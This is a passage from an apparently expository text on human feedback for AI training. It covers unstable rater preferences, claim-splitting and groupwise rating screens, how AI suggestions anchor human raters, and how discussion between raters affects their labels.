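A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and responds because somebody asked, so it reveals nothing about their values. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. A constructed preference reveals something, but the person forms it on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the occasion. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings. Measurement artifacts,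 such as a high score from someone who misread the task, are a separate category in the scheme and reveal nothing about values either.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, the dataset of answers that participants rated out of 100, where the same person gave a model's identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant said "Hello" to the model three times, got the same friendly reply each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

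The number of non-attitudes depends heavily on the researchers' own judgment. They classified all 18 cases about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and they present this pattern as support for their scheme. But they classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the pattern was nearly guaranteed.

Differences in context are also a simpler explanation for some of the changes. PRISM participants often saw several models' answers to one prompt, and the same person might give a standard greeting 100 next to a garbled reply and 50 next to a warmer one. The researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but not the competing answers or the earlier conversation, so a person with perfectly stable tastes could still give different scores.

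The wording of a request can also change its rating. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the requests as equivalent, but the average across 91 raters was 79.6 for the first and 64.7 for the second. This drop suggests more than a lack of opinion, which should scatter ratings in both directions. Perhaps "maximize reactor power output" sounded more like engineering and "ignoring alarms" more like sabotage.

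Even when everything on the screen is the same, a changed choice can come from a weak preference. Suppose someone prefers answer A to answer B but, because of passing moods and lapses of attention, picks A only 80% of the time. The chance of making the same choice twice is

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

That matches how often participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their earlier choices. But people would also repeat 68% of their choices if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. We can't distinguish these situations by having people judge each pair twice. If people could judge each pair ten times without remembering their earlier choices, they would make the same choice every time on about 11% of pairs in the first situation and 36% in the second.

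Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. So inconsistency is good evidence that a single label is unreliable, but not that the rater has no preference. Consistency doesn't prove much either, since a rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and used a score of 50 to separate harmful from harmless. They compared draws from all raters with draws from only the more consistent half or the less consistent half.

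The 18.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the counts in the paper's appendix. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the combined count of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If the simulation covered 150 prompts, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Using a random half of the raters might also have changed some of those verdicts, but the researchers didn't include that comparison.

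What "inconsistent" means here matters more than the exact percentage. The raters in this analysis didn't judge anything twice. The researchers looked at how much a rater's scores varied across *different* prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random selections of the same rater's scores. Imagine five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions:

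| | Scores for the five prompts |
|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90, 92, 95, 97, 100 |
| Rater 2 | 5, 20, 50, 80, 100 |

If their scores on other themes vary by similar amounts, Rater 2 is classed as much less consistent, but may simply be better at telling the prompts apart. The filter would remove Rater 2 and keep the rater who finds everything about self-harm dangerous.

This could help explain why the more consistent half of raters rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive, and they say that filtering shifts the mean by this amount. But 13.2 is the difference between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points if both halves rated similar numbers of prompts.

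The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of raters can change safety labels, but it doesn't show that the removed raters lacked preferences. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

Their advice on repeated items is more convincing. They suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of items twice, with at least 20 others in between. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250. The repeats would measure how often raters change their answers, though not why.

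### Splitting two answers into claims

Most of these experiments rearranged ordinary questions, but some designers have changed how the outputs themselves appear. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes two such screens, both of which Shi helped build.

Raters use DxHF to compare two written answers. A separate language model breaks each answer into individual factual claims, and the screen lists the two sets side by side. Lines connect similar claims, with a keyword between them, and claims less relevant to the prompt appear fainter. Moving the pointer over a claim highlights the corresponding parts. Raters can sort the claims by relevance or in their original order, and can switch back to the full text. They then choose one answer, as on an ordinary screen.

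Shi presents DxHF as a way to improve the quality of feedback, but the overview gives no accuracy figures or times. Its design should help with some known problems. The list puts each claim on its own line, so raters may be less likely to miss one from the end of a long answer, which PreferRead raters sometimes skipped. It also removes headings and bold type, which can sway raters. If a friendly cleaning guide ends by recommending bleach and ammonia, the list would show that advice separately from the friendly steps around it.

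The rater then depends on the model that made the list. If the model leaves out the bleach claim, or fades it because it seems less relevant, the screen hides the claim the rater needed to see. A list can also lose whatever isn't a separate claim, such as the order of the steps, a gap in the reasoning or the "probably" that made a statement accurate. Raters can check the full text, but if they do so every time, the list saves them no time. The dataset still doesn't record which claim decided the choice.

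A fair test would have raters compare the same pairs of answers on an ordinary screen and on DxHF, with errors planted in some answers, and measure how many errors they catch and how long they take. It should include pairs for which the list is wrong, because otherwise it would measure only how much an accurate list helps.

### Comparing groups of behaviors

Interactive groupwise comparison is meant to reduce the number of judgments needed to train agents, such as virtual robots, to move in a simulated environment. The usual method shows a rater two clips at a time, while this screen arranges many recorded behaviors in a circular chart, with similar movements on neighboring branches. The rater selects two groups, watches them side by side and says which is better. Lines across the chart show earlier preferences and suggested next comparisons.

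Comparing groups of behaviors reduces the number of judgments raters need to make. If a rater prefers a group of five behaviors to a group of four, that one judgment implies 5 × 4 = 20 pairwise preferences, which the system can sample to train a reward model. On InstructGPT's screen, raters similarly ranked four to nine text answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

Twenty implied preferences are worth less than 20 separate judgments, because a mistake about a group affects many pairs. Even a sensible judgment about two groups can be wrong about some of their members. If one of the five behaviors in the preferred group is worse than all four in the other, four of the 20 implied preferences are false. The chart groups behaviors by how similar the movements look, so a group can include both a robot that keeps walking and one that walks in nearly the same way until it falls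 over.

Shi says that the method reduces the work of giving feedback while maintaining its quality, but the overview again gives no measurements. The claim may not hold for text even if it holds for robots. A person can watch several short clips at once and notice a robot stumbling in one of them, but nine written answers take roughly nine times as long to read as one. A rater who compared groups of answers without reading them all could approve several unread answers with a single click.

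## What AI suggestions and critiques on the screen do to human judgement

DxHF rearranges an answer into a list of claims but leaves the decision to the rater. Other screens show an AI's opinion beside the text, which is meant to help raters work faster and miss less. Most experiments on such screens used crowdworkers, and only some had them judge model-written text.

### Verdicts and material to check

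Take the cleaning guide that ends by recommending a mixture of bleach and ammonia. A screen could place any of these beside it:

- a proposed label, such as "unsafe"
- a confidence score, such as 90%
- an explanation of how the AI arrived at the label
- a critique, which lists alleged faults ("this mixture gives off toxic gas")
- retrieved evidence, such as a quotation from a poison center's website
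- a highlight on the sentence about ammonia

The label and the score are verdicts that the rater can accept or reject but can't check. The quotation is material the rater can check, but the rater still has to work out how it relates to the guide. Explanations and critiques combine verdicts with material to check. A critique can lead the rater to a real fault that takes seconds to confirm, but it also implies that the answer is bad. Even highlighting a sentence suggests a fault, much as Sergeant Duke did by pointing at the television screen.

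An early test of critiques used CriticGPT, a model that McAleese and others presented in 2024 to look for bugs in computer code. According to Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also mention a trade-off between thoroughness and hallucination, in which a critic that reports more of the real faults also tends to invent more.

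### When is it worth having a person review the AI?

Suppose an AI chooses between two answers and is right 85% of the time. A person reviews each choice and either accepts it or switches to the other answer. They accept 95% of the right choices and 60% of the wrong ones. Over 10,000 comparisons, this happens:

| | Person accepts | Person switches |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (8,500)** | 8,075 correct labels | 425 wrong labels |
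| **AI wrong (1,500)** | 900 wrong labels | 600 correct labels |

Together, the person and the AI get 8,675 of the 10,000 labels right, or 86.75%. The person fixes 600 of the AI's mistakes but introduces 425 new ones, so reviewing all 10,000 labels adds only 175 correct ones to the AI's total.

More generally, suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, and the person switches away from wrong choices at a rate $c$ and from right choices at a rate $r$. Reviewing improves accuracy only if

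$$(1-p)\,c > p\,r \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{r} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the person has to reject wrong choices at no less than 5.7 times the rate of right ones to avoid lowering accuracy. This person rejects 40% of wrong choices and 5% of right ones, a ratio of eight, which is just good enough. If the AI improved to 95% and the person didn't change, the required ratio would be 19, and their reviews would lower accuracy from 95% to 92.25%.

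The person accepted 60% of the AI's wrong choices, but that alone doesn't show that the AI misled them. The AI may have been wrong on hard comparisons that the person would have got wrong anyway. To find out, we need to know how people do on the same items without the suggestion, which a control group can show.

### Labels suggested by GPT-4

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included such a group. They preregistered their experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, and recruited 410 annotators on Prolific, who made over 7,000 annotations. The texts were things people had said, not model outputs, and came mainly from a set of 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about community resources and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus," or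 none. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label normally counted if at least three of them applied it.

The control group labeled the excerpts without help. Three other groups received GPT-4's suggested labels. One saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags," another saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI," and the third saw them already highlighted among the answer options. The researchers also tried a list of suggestions from Llama 3.1, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4's list on 200 excerpts from Boston, which had a different set of 41 labels.

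There was no sign that the suggestions saved time, although the researchers had predicted they would. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without help, 78 or 79 seconds with a list, and 66 seconds with highlighted labels. However, only the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. This may account for the difference, so the results don't prove that the suggestions slowed anyone down.

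Assisted annotators of the New York excerpts were more confident in their answers and felt that they understood the task and the community better, but they did no better or worse on questions that tested their understanding. The researchers made these questions easy by picking cases on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. As a result, the questions would reveal an annotator who had stopped paying attention but not one who had a slightly worse grasp of the labels.

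The effect on the labels was much larger. This table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also applied:

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. All five annotators agreed most often when the labels were already highlighted. Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the screen showed that they came from AI, so disclosure probably does little to prevent anchoring, in which a value or label seen first influences a later judgment.

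These changes could mislead anyone who used the labels to study the conversations. Without suggestions, the label "Basing decisions on data" applied to four of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. With GPT-4's list on the screen, it applied to 19 of the same excerpts and tied for second. A health department reading the second set of labels might decide to publish more statistics.

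### Why the model then gets a better score

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with labels from people. Schroeder and colleagues did this using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the people's labels with the share of the people's labels that the model found. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its list. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For one label, about health education and support, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

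GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. Only the answer key had changed, because people had copied many of GPT-4's labels into it. The same thing happens in the example of 10,000 comparisons. The AI is right 85% of the time, but the person accepts 8,975 of its choices, so it appears to be 89.75% accurate when scored against the reviewed labels. If the person had accepted every choice, the AI would have scored 100% whatever its true accuracy.

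But the suggestions may have improved some labels. An unassisted annotator has to keep 20 labels in mind and can easily overlook one that fits, and if three of the five overlook it, it is left out of the answer key. A suggestion would remind them of it. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted annotators, so the models might have applied the labels more consistently, or they might have made the same mistakes. GPT-4's real performance may be closer to 0.79 than to 0.47, but the score isn't evidence of this, because copying bad suggestions would also have raised it.

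Suggestions inflate agreement between raters in the same way, so a rise in kappa after a project adds suggestions is weak evidence that the labels have improved.

### Reviewing an AI that didn't exist

If reviewers let errors through, the people running a project need to know which errors and which reviewers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure for one year and one type of emission, "according to the AI," and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, without an AI, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how.

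Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions at the bottom of the screen. People can find a misplaced number by looking carefully, but to find a misapplied definition they must also understand it. This is a problem when people approve an AI's work on a screen, because a good model will make few typing errors, and most of its remaining mistakes may be ones that require this understanding to catch.

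Each participant checked ten tables, and the first three suggestions were all right for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the other seven, so three early mistakes didn't make people more suspicious. A bonus of 0.75 pounds for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't improve accuracy, but the bonus was small and people may already have been doing their best.

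The researchers also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%) but no different in a regression that adjusted for other factors. Beck and colleagues emphasize the missed errors, but having to find the right figure may also have made some people realize that the AI's figure was correct.

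A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Skeptics let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but the advantage may depend on how often the suggestions were wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong, which suits a suspicious reviewer. Suppose an enthusiast rejects 60% of wrong figures and 15% of right ones, and a skeptic rejects 70% and 22%. With four wrong figures in seven, the skeptic wins by 73% to 71%. If the AI were right 85% of the time, the enthusiast would win by 81% to 77%. (These rates are invented.)

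Because everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, the results can't show whether people would have done better without them.

### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared different kinds of help on a task much closer to ordinary rating. Prolific workers judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's model, were factually accurate. The full set had 1,918 sentences, all reliably labelled by high-quality raters. The AI assistant split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave it as the assistant's confidence.

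The AI assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers without help and 80.6% for a majority vote of several workers. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right about only 60.5%, while the workers' majority was right about 71.3%. Using the workers' majority for those sentences and the assistant's verdict for the rest was more accurate than either alone, at 89.3% overall.

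The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with those 280 difficult sentences, on which the assistant had done worse than people. They divided workers into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output. A "debate" group saw two complete arguments, one for each verdict.

| What workers saw | Workers' accuracy when the AI was right | Workers' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
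|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than without help |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than without help |
| Two opposing arguments | no significant change | no significant change |

Showing search results and selected quotations together was the only form of help that was useful when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but caused over-reliance when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Search results without the quotations made no difference. The debate may have failed because it contained twice as much text as any other form of help, and people may have ignored it.

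A quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. If the assistant finds the right page about a tennis champion but misreads a date, someone who sees only the quotation can still read the date correctly. Adding a fluent paragraph that explains the wrong date gives that person a reason not to check the quotation. Wen and colleagues' evaluators seem to have had the same difficulty with consistent arguments for wrong answers.

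When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with a confidence score significantly lowered accuracy ($p = 0.042$), but showing the verdict alone did not. The first result only narrowly met the threshold for significance and the second only narrowly missed it, so the two displays may hardly have differed in their effect, and the results do not establish that adding the score lowered accuracy.

The advantage of evidence is also less certain than the table suggests. The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but the study tested nine kinds of help, any of which could have shown a gain by chance. The size of the gain is also unclear. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 69.3% for the unassisted group and 73.3% for the evidence group, but the first row of the table implies about 67% for the unassisted group.

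In a larger follow-up, workers with search results and quotations judged the difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest. Accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, two points more than with unassisted workers. Practice alone may explain about half of that gain. The researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the workers had practiced. In a later round, individual workers without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Combining workers' judgments with the AI's gave 90.3%, apparently without any assistance.

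In that later round, evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and workers were less accurate with the full output, with verdict and confidence, than with no help. Professional raters do the same task for weeks, so they may be more like these practiced workers than the beginners the evidence helped.

### Offering more than one answer

A screen can also show several possible answers and let the person choose, which in principle should weaken the pull of any one suggestion. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was low. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. They improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by noticing mistakes. Accuracy rose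 by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, in October 2026. (This is not the Shi who helped build DxHF.) The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 Prolific workers on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by a model, and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. Three people judged each item without help, three saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, and three worked through smaller questions that Gemini had prepared. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from simply taking the leading candidate.

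From the reported rates, we can work out how often the majority of three people was right, as a share of all items:

| | Without help | With Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| **Right where Sonnet was right** | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| **Right where Sonnet was wrong** | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| **Total** | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Total accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. The second row matters most to a project that already has Sonnet's answers, because people can only improve on those answers where Sonnet was wrong. With Gemini's smaller questions, total accuracy alone would have suggested a success because it rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

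Raters also did poorly when a correct answer was on the screen. On lie detection items where Sonnet's favorite candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the responses that chose a candidate chose the right one. Picking at random from the candidates, of which there were at most three, would have been right at least a third of the time. Raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favored, so perhaps its explanation for the wrong answer was more convincing. The wrong answers to these items may also look better to everyone.

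Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison of the conditions does not establish that the assistance caused the differences. They also judged whether the model was right from answers it gave separately, not from the advice raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the model could search the web when giving those separate answers but not when assisting. Accuracy on one of these, a set of factual questions, fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's candidates, and some of that drop may come from poor advice. Still, Xu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues also found that verdicts and ready-made answers mainly help where the AI is already right.

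### When the model under training writes the notes

RedNote, a Chinese social platform, uses human judgments to calibrate the reward system for its search assistant, which writes an answer instead of listing links. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, the rating screen shows the user's query, the candidate answers, the notes that the search retrieved, and an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the model being trained.

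The model's analysis of the query gives raters useful context, but if the model misunderstands the query, its analysis could mislead them too. In one of the paper's examples, a visitor asks which gate to use for Baixi, a scenic area, and an earlier version of the model gives directions to the West Slope entrance. If the analysis had stated that the visitor wanted the West Slope, a rater who doesn't know the mountain might have marked the wrong directions as a good answer, and the reward system would have learned to score the mistake highly.

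RedNote's researchers recognize a related danger, that raters will trust the reasoning of the AI judges that make up the reward system. They therefore use two groups. A blind group scores answers from the query and the answer text, while an assisted group also sees the judges' reasoning and citations. When the groups' scores differ, senior experts decide. The arrangement is sensible, but the paper doesn't report how often the groups differed or which was more accurate. It's also unclear whether the blind group sees the analysis of the user's intent.

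### Judging first and other remedies

A project can have raters record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on the AI, apparently because it makes people think about the question. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this on rating tasks, but neither group tried it.

They also did not measure how long annotation takes when people see the suggestion only after making their own judgement, but Schroeder and colleagues' times allow a rough estimate. Unassisted annotators needed 54 seconds per excerpt, and looking at a suggestion afterward might take another 15. The total would be 69 seconds, which is within the 66 to 79 seconds that people spent when the suggestions were there from the start. If suggestions don't save time, a project would lose little by delaying them.

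Raters would need a second look only at items where they and the AI disagreed. Suppose the AI is right about 85% of two-choice comparisons, the rater is right about 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 3,250 comparisons in 10,000. The AI would be right in 2,125 of those and the rater in 1,125, so a rater who always kept their first answer would be wrong in most of them. Having raters judge before they see the AI's answer could therefore replace over-reliance with stubbornness. It does give the project first labels that the AI hasn't influenced, which can be used to score the model without inflating its results.

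When the AI was right, workers in Jain and colleagues' experiment were right 79.3% of the time if they saw only search results and quotations, and 86% of the time if they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Hiding the reasoning and verdict is worth that loss of about seven points if the aim is to catch the AI's mistakes, but perhaps not if the AI is almost always right and nobody plans to use the labels to evaluate it.

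Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another supply the correction, so that nobody can avoid work by accepting a suggestion. This might increase false alarms, since participants who didn't have to type a correction also rejected more correct figures.

A project can also leave people out of most decisions and send them only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points this way, although they chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, because their model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below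 the better of the two sources, human or AI. Unassisted people and Sonnet together would have reached 78.0% if the researchers could always have picked whichever was right, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone, but neither the model's confidence nor the raters' was a good enough guide to who was right. This arrangement also means that nobody checks the answers about which the AI is confident and wrong.

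## What discussion does to raters' labels

A colleague's opinion can sway a rater much as an AI's suggestion does, but a colleague can also answer questions and change their mind. People running labeling projects therefore have to decide whether and when raters should talk to each other. In most of the studies in this section, people labeled text or images that were not produced by a model. The main exception is a study in which two people judged transcripts of AI agents.

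### Four ways to settle on one label

Suppose three raters label the cleaning guide that ends by recommending bleach mixed with ammonia. Two skim the ending and mark the guide safe, while the third reads it and marks the guide unsafe.

If the project takes a vote, the guide goes into the dataset labeled safe. Voting is easy to run, partly because the raters never have to be available at the same time.

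If the raters discuss the guide and then relabel it, the third rater can point to the last line, and the others will presumably change their labels. The project may still count votes at the end.

In a calibration session, raters compare their judgments on a few shared items to agree on how to apply the guidelines. For example, they might decide that one dangerous step makes a whole how-to guide unsafe. Their earlier labels don't change unless the project asks for relabeling, but the session should affect how they label later guides.

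A senior adjudicator reads the guide and the conflicting labels, then decides alone. RedNote's experts do this when its blind and assisted groups give different scores. Adjudicators usually see only disputed items, so they can miss errors that all the raters share. If all three raters had skimmed the guide's ending and agreed on a label, nobody would have sent the guide to an adjudicator.

### Why raters should write down a label before they talk

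Suppose each of three raters is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

Now suppose the raters meet before anyone has recorded a label, and two of them go along with whoever speaks first. The group is right only when the first speaker is, 70% of the time, so the project has paid three people for one person's judgment. Its agreement figures will still look excellent because the three always agree, whereas independent raters would be unanimous on only 37% of items.

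Copying only some of the time also makes voting much less useful. If the second and third raters each copy the first rater's label half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the majority is right 72.1% of the time, and three quarters of the benefit of voting is lost.

Recording labels first doesn't rule out a discussion afterward. Over 1,000 items, the independent labels would fall out like this:

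| Independent labels | Items | The vote is |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 343 | right |
| Two right, one wrong | 441 | right |
| One right, two wrong | 189 | wrong |
| All three wrong | 27 | wrong |

Discussing the split items can correct up to 189 of them, if the one rater who is right persuades the others, but it can also introduce up to 441 errors, if the one rater who is wrong persuades the others. Suppose dissenters win 60% of their arguments when they are right and 10% when they are wrong. Discussion then corrects 113 items and introduces 44 errors, and accuracy rises to 85.3%. If dissenters instead win 30% of their arguments when they are wrong, accuracy falls to 76.5%, which is worse than the vote. To match the vote's accuracy, dissenters have to win about 2.3 times as often when they are right as when they are wrong (441 divided by 189).

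In the same table, the vote is right on 441 of the 630 split items, or 70%, so an adjudicator must be right on more than 70% of them to improve on it. One who is right on 85% would bring overall accuracy to about 88%. Split items are probably harder than most, so a senior person's usual accuracy likely overstates how well they would do on them.

### When the lone dissenter is right

Discussion should improve raters' labels if it's easier to argue for the truth than for a mistake. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system based on this idea, in which crowdworkers learn how to argue and then debate their answers over several turns. On a task based on the word-association game Codenames, discussion raised individual workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. On another task, deciding whether a sentence states a particular relation between a person and a place, it raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points.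 Earlier systems, which showed workers each other's reasons but didn't let them reply, raised it by 6.8 points.

*Cicero* also gives a good reason not to rely on votes for hard items, which is that the majority may be confused. If each of three raters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

The gains are impressive, but both tasks have a correct answer that people may well recognize once someone explains it. A rater who prefers the shorter of two good answers has no comparable way to show other raters that the choice is correct.

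Some of the benefit of having a partner doesn't require talking. If each rater has a 60% chance of noticing the ammonia, two raters who read separately and pool their notes will catch it 84% of the time. Psychologists call this statistical facilitation. Lewandowsky, in *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin*, describes an experiment by Brennan and Enns in which pairs searched a picture for targets and did better than pooling could explain, with closer friends gaining more. Searching a picture is very different from rating an answer, but rating experiments could make the same comparison between raters who talk and the pooled notes of raters who don't.

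### Disagreements that talk can and can't resolve

The tasks in *Cicero* all had correct answers. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared the person-and-place task with one that may not have a correct answer, judging whether a text is sarcastic.

Crowdworkers first labeled ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence. The system then put them in groups of three, each with exactly one dissenter, to discuss the text in a chat window under pseudonyms. The discussions took place in two rounds, an hour apart. Each worker then chose one of the two original labels or a third option, "irresolvable," without seeing what the others had chosen. The researchers also gave workers with few disagreements extra texts to label, so that nobody could avoid work by guessing what most people would say.

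The experiment supported earlier findings that discussion can make answers more accurate. Whether a disagreement could be resolved depended on how much the workers disagreed at first, why they disagreed, and the amount and quality of their discussion. Workers chose how much to write beyond the one comment required per round, so the link between the amount of discussion and resolution doesn't prove that more discussion would have resolved more disagreements.

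The list of reasons workers could choose from is useful for any rating project: other people might define the category differently or miss an important detail; the text might lack context or contain contradictory evidence; and judging it might take expertise or come down to taste.

When a rater has missed a detail, someone only needs to point it out. Disagreements over definitions take longer, but a group can settle them and write the answer into the guidelines. Discussion can't supply context that nobody in the group has, and when raters differ in taste, it's not obvious that agreement should be the goal. The "irresolvable" option lets raters report that they still disagree instead of giving in. An ordinary form that accepts only A, B or a tie would record their disagreement as a tie, as if they had found the answers equally good.

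### Meetings about definitions

In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) tried to resolve disagreements over definitions through regular meetings. They hired American raters through a staffing agency and formed two groups of four, though the total in the abstract is seven. The raters labeled 11,973 comments from news sites for six qualities, including curiosity, compassion and moral outrage.

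Each group began with three 90-minute training sessions. Raters labeled examples separately, discussed their differences with a trainer, and helped improve the definitions, which the researchers then finalized. After that, the raters labeled alone but met every week to go over their agreement figures and the comments they found hard to label.

The researchers could compare the results for five of the qualities with an earlier dataset from crowdworkers who had no such meetings. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.52 in the new dataset and 0.27 in the old one. The biggest gain was for curiosity, from 0.19 to 0.63.

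The meetings may explain only part of the higher agreement, because the researchers didn't assign raters to the two methods at random. The new raters had passed a 30-minute interview in which they explained their reasoning aloud, and they did the work for ten weeks. The researchers had also used a model to select comments likely to show the qualities, which could have affected alpha because it depends on how common a label is.

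Better definitions alone might explain some of the gain. Before hiring anyone, the researchers ran two pilot studies with 40 crowdworkers each. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first. They then refined the definitions, and without any group meetings, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second.

The raters found the meetings valuable. Several said that hearing how colleagues approached a comment helped them refine their own approach. One reported that annotators had to devise more specific definitions as the project went on, although the official definitions no longer changed. If so, some of the agreement depended on unwritten rules that a new rater, or a researcher using the dataset, would not know.

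*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that could prevent this. It picks out items that people disagree about for reasons other than ambiguity in the item, and has them explain their criteria to each other. They then write a guideline for similar cases, so everyone can read what they worked out. They don't have to agree on a label for the original item.

A shared rule can still be a bad one, whether or not it is written down. None of the raters who answered Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' demographic survey placed themselves at or to the right of the political center. Such a group might easily agree on which comments express moral outrage when a more politically mixed group would argue about it.

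### Categories that disappeared in the group

For one chapter of the dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) studied six annotators, including a researcher on the project, as they labeled Twitter and Reddit posts for hostility to autistic people. After each round, the annotators discussed the sentences they had disagreed on, and the researchers revised the labels in response.

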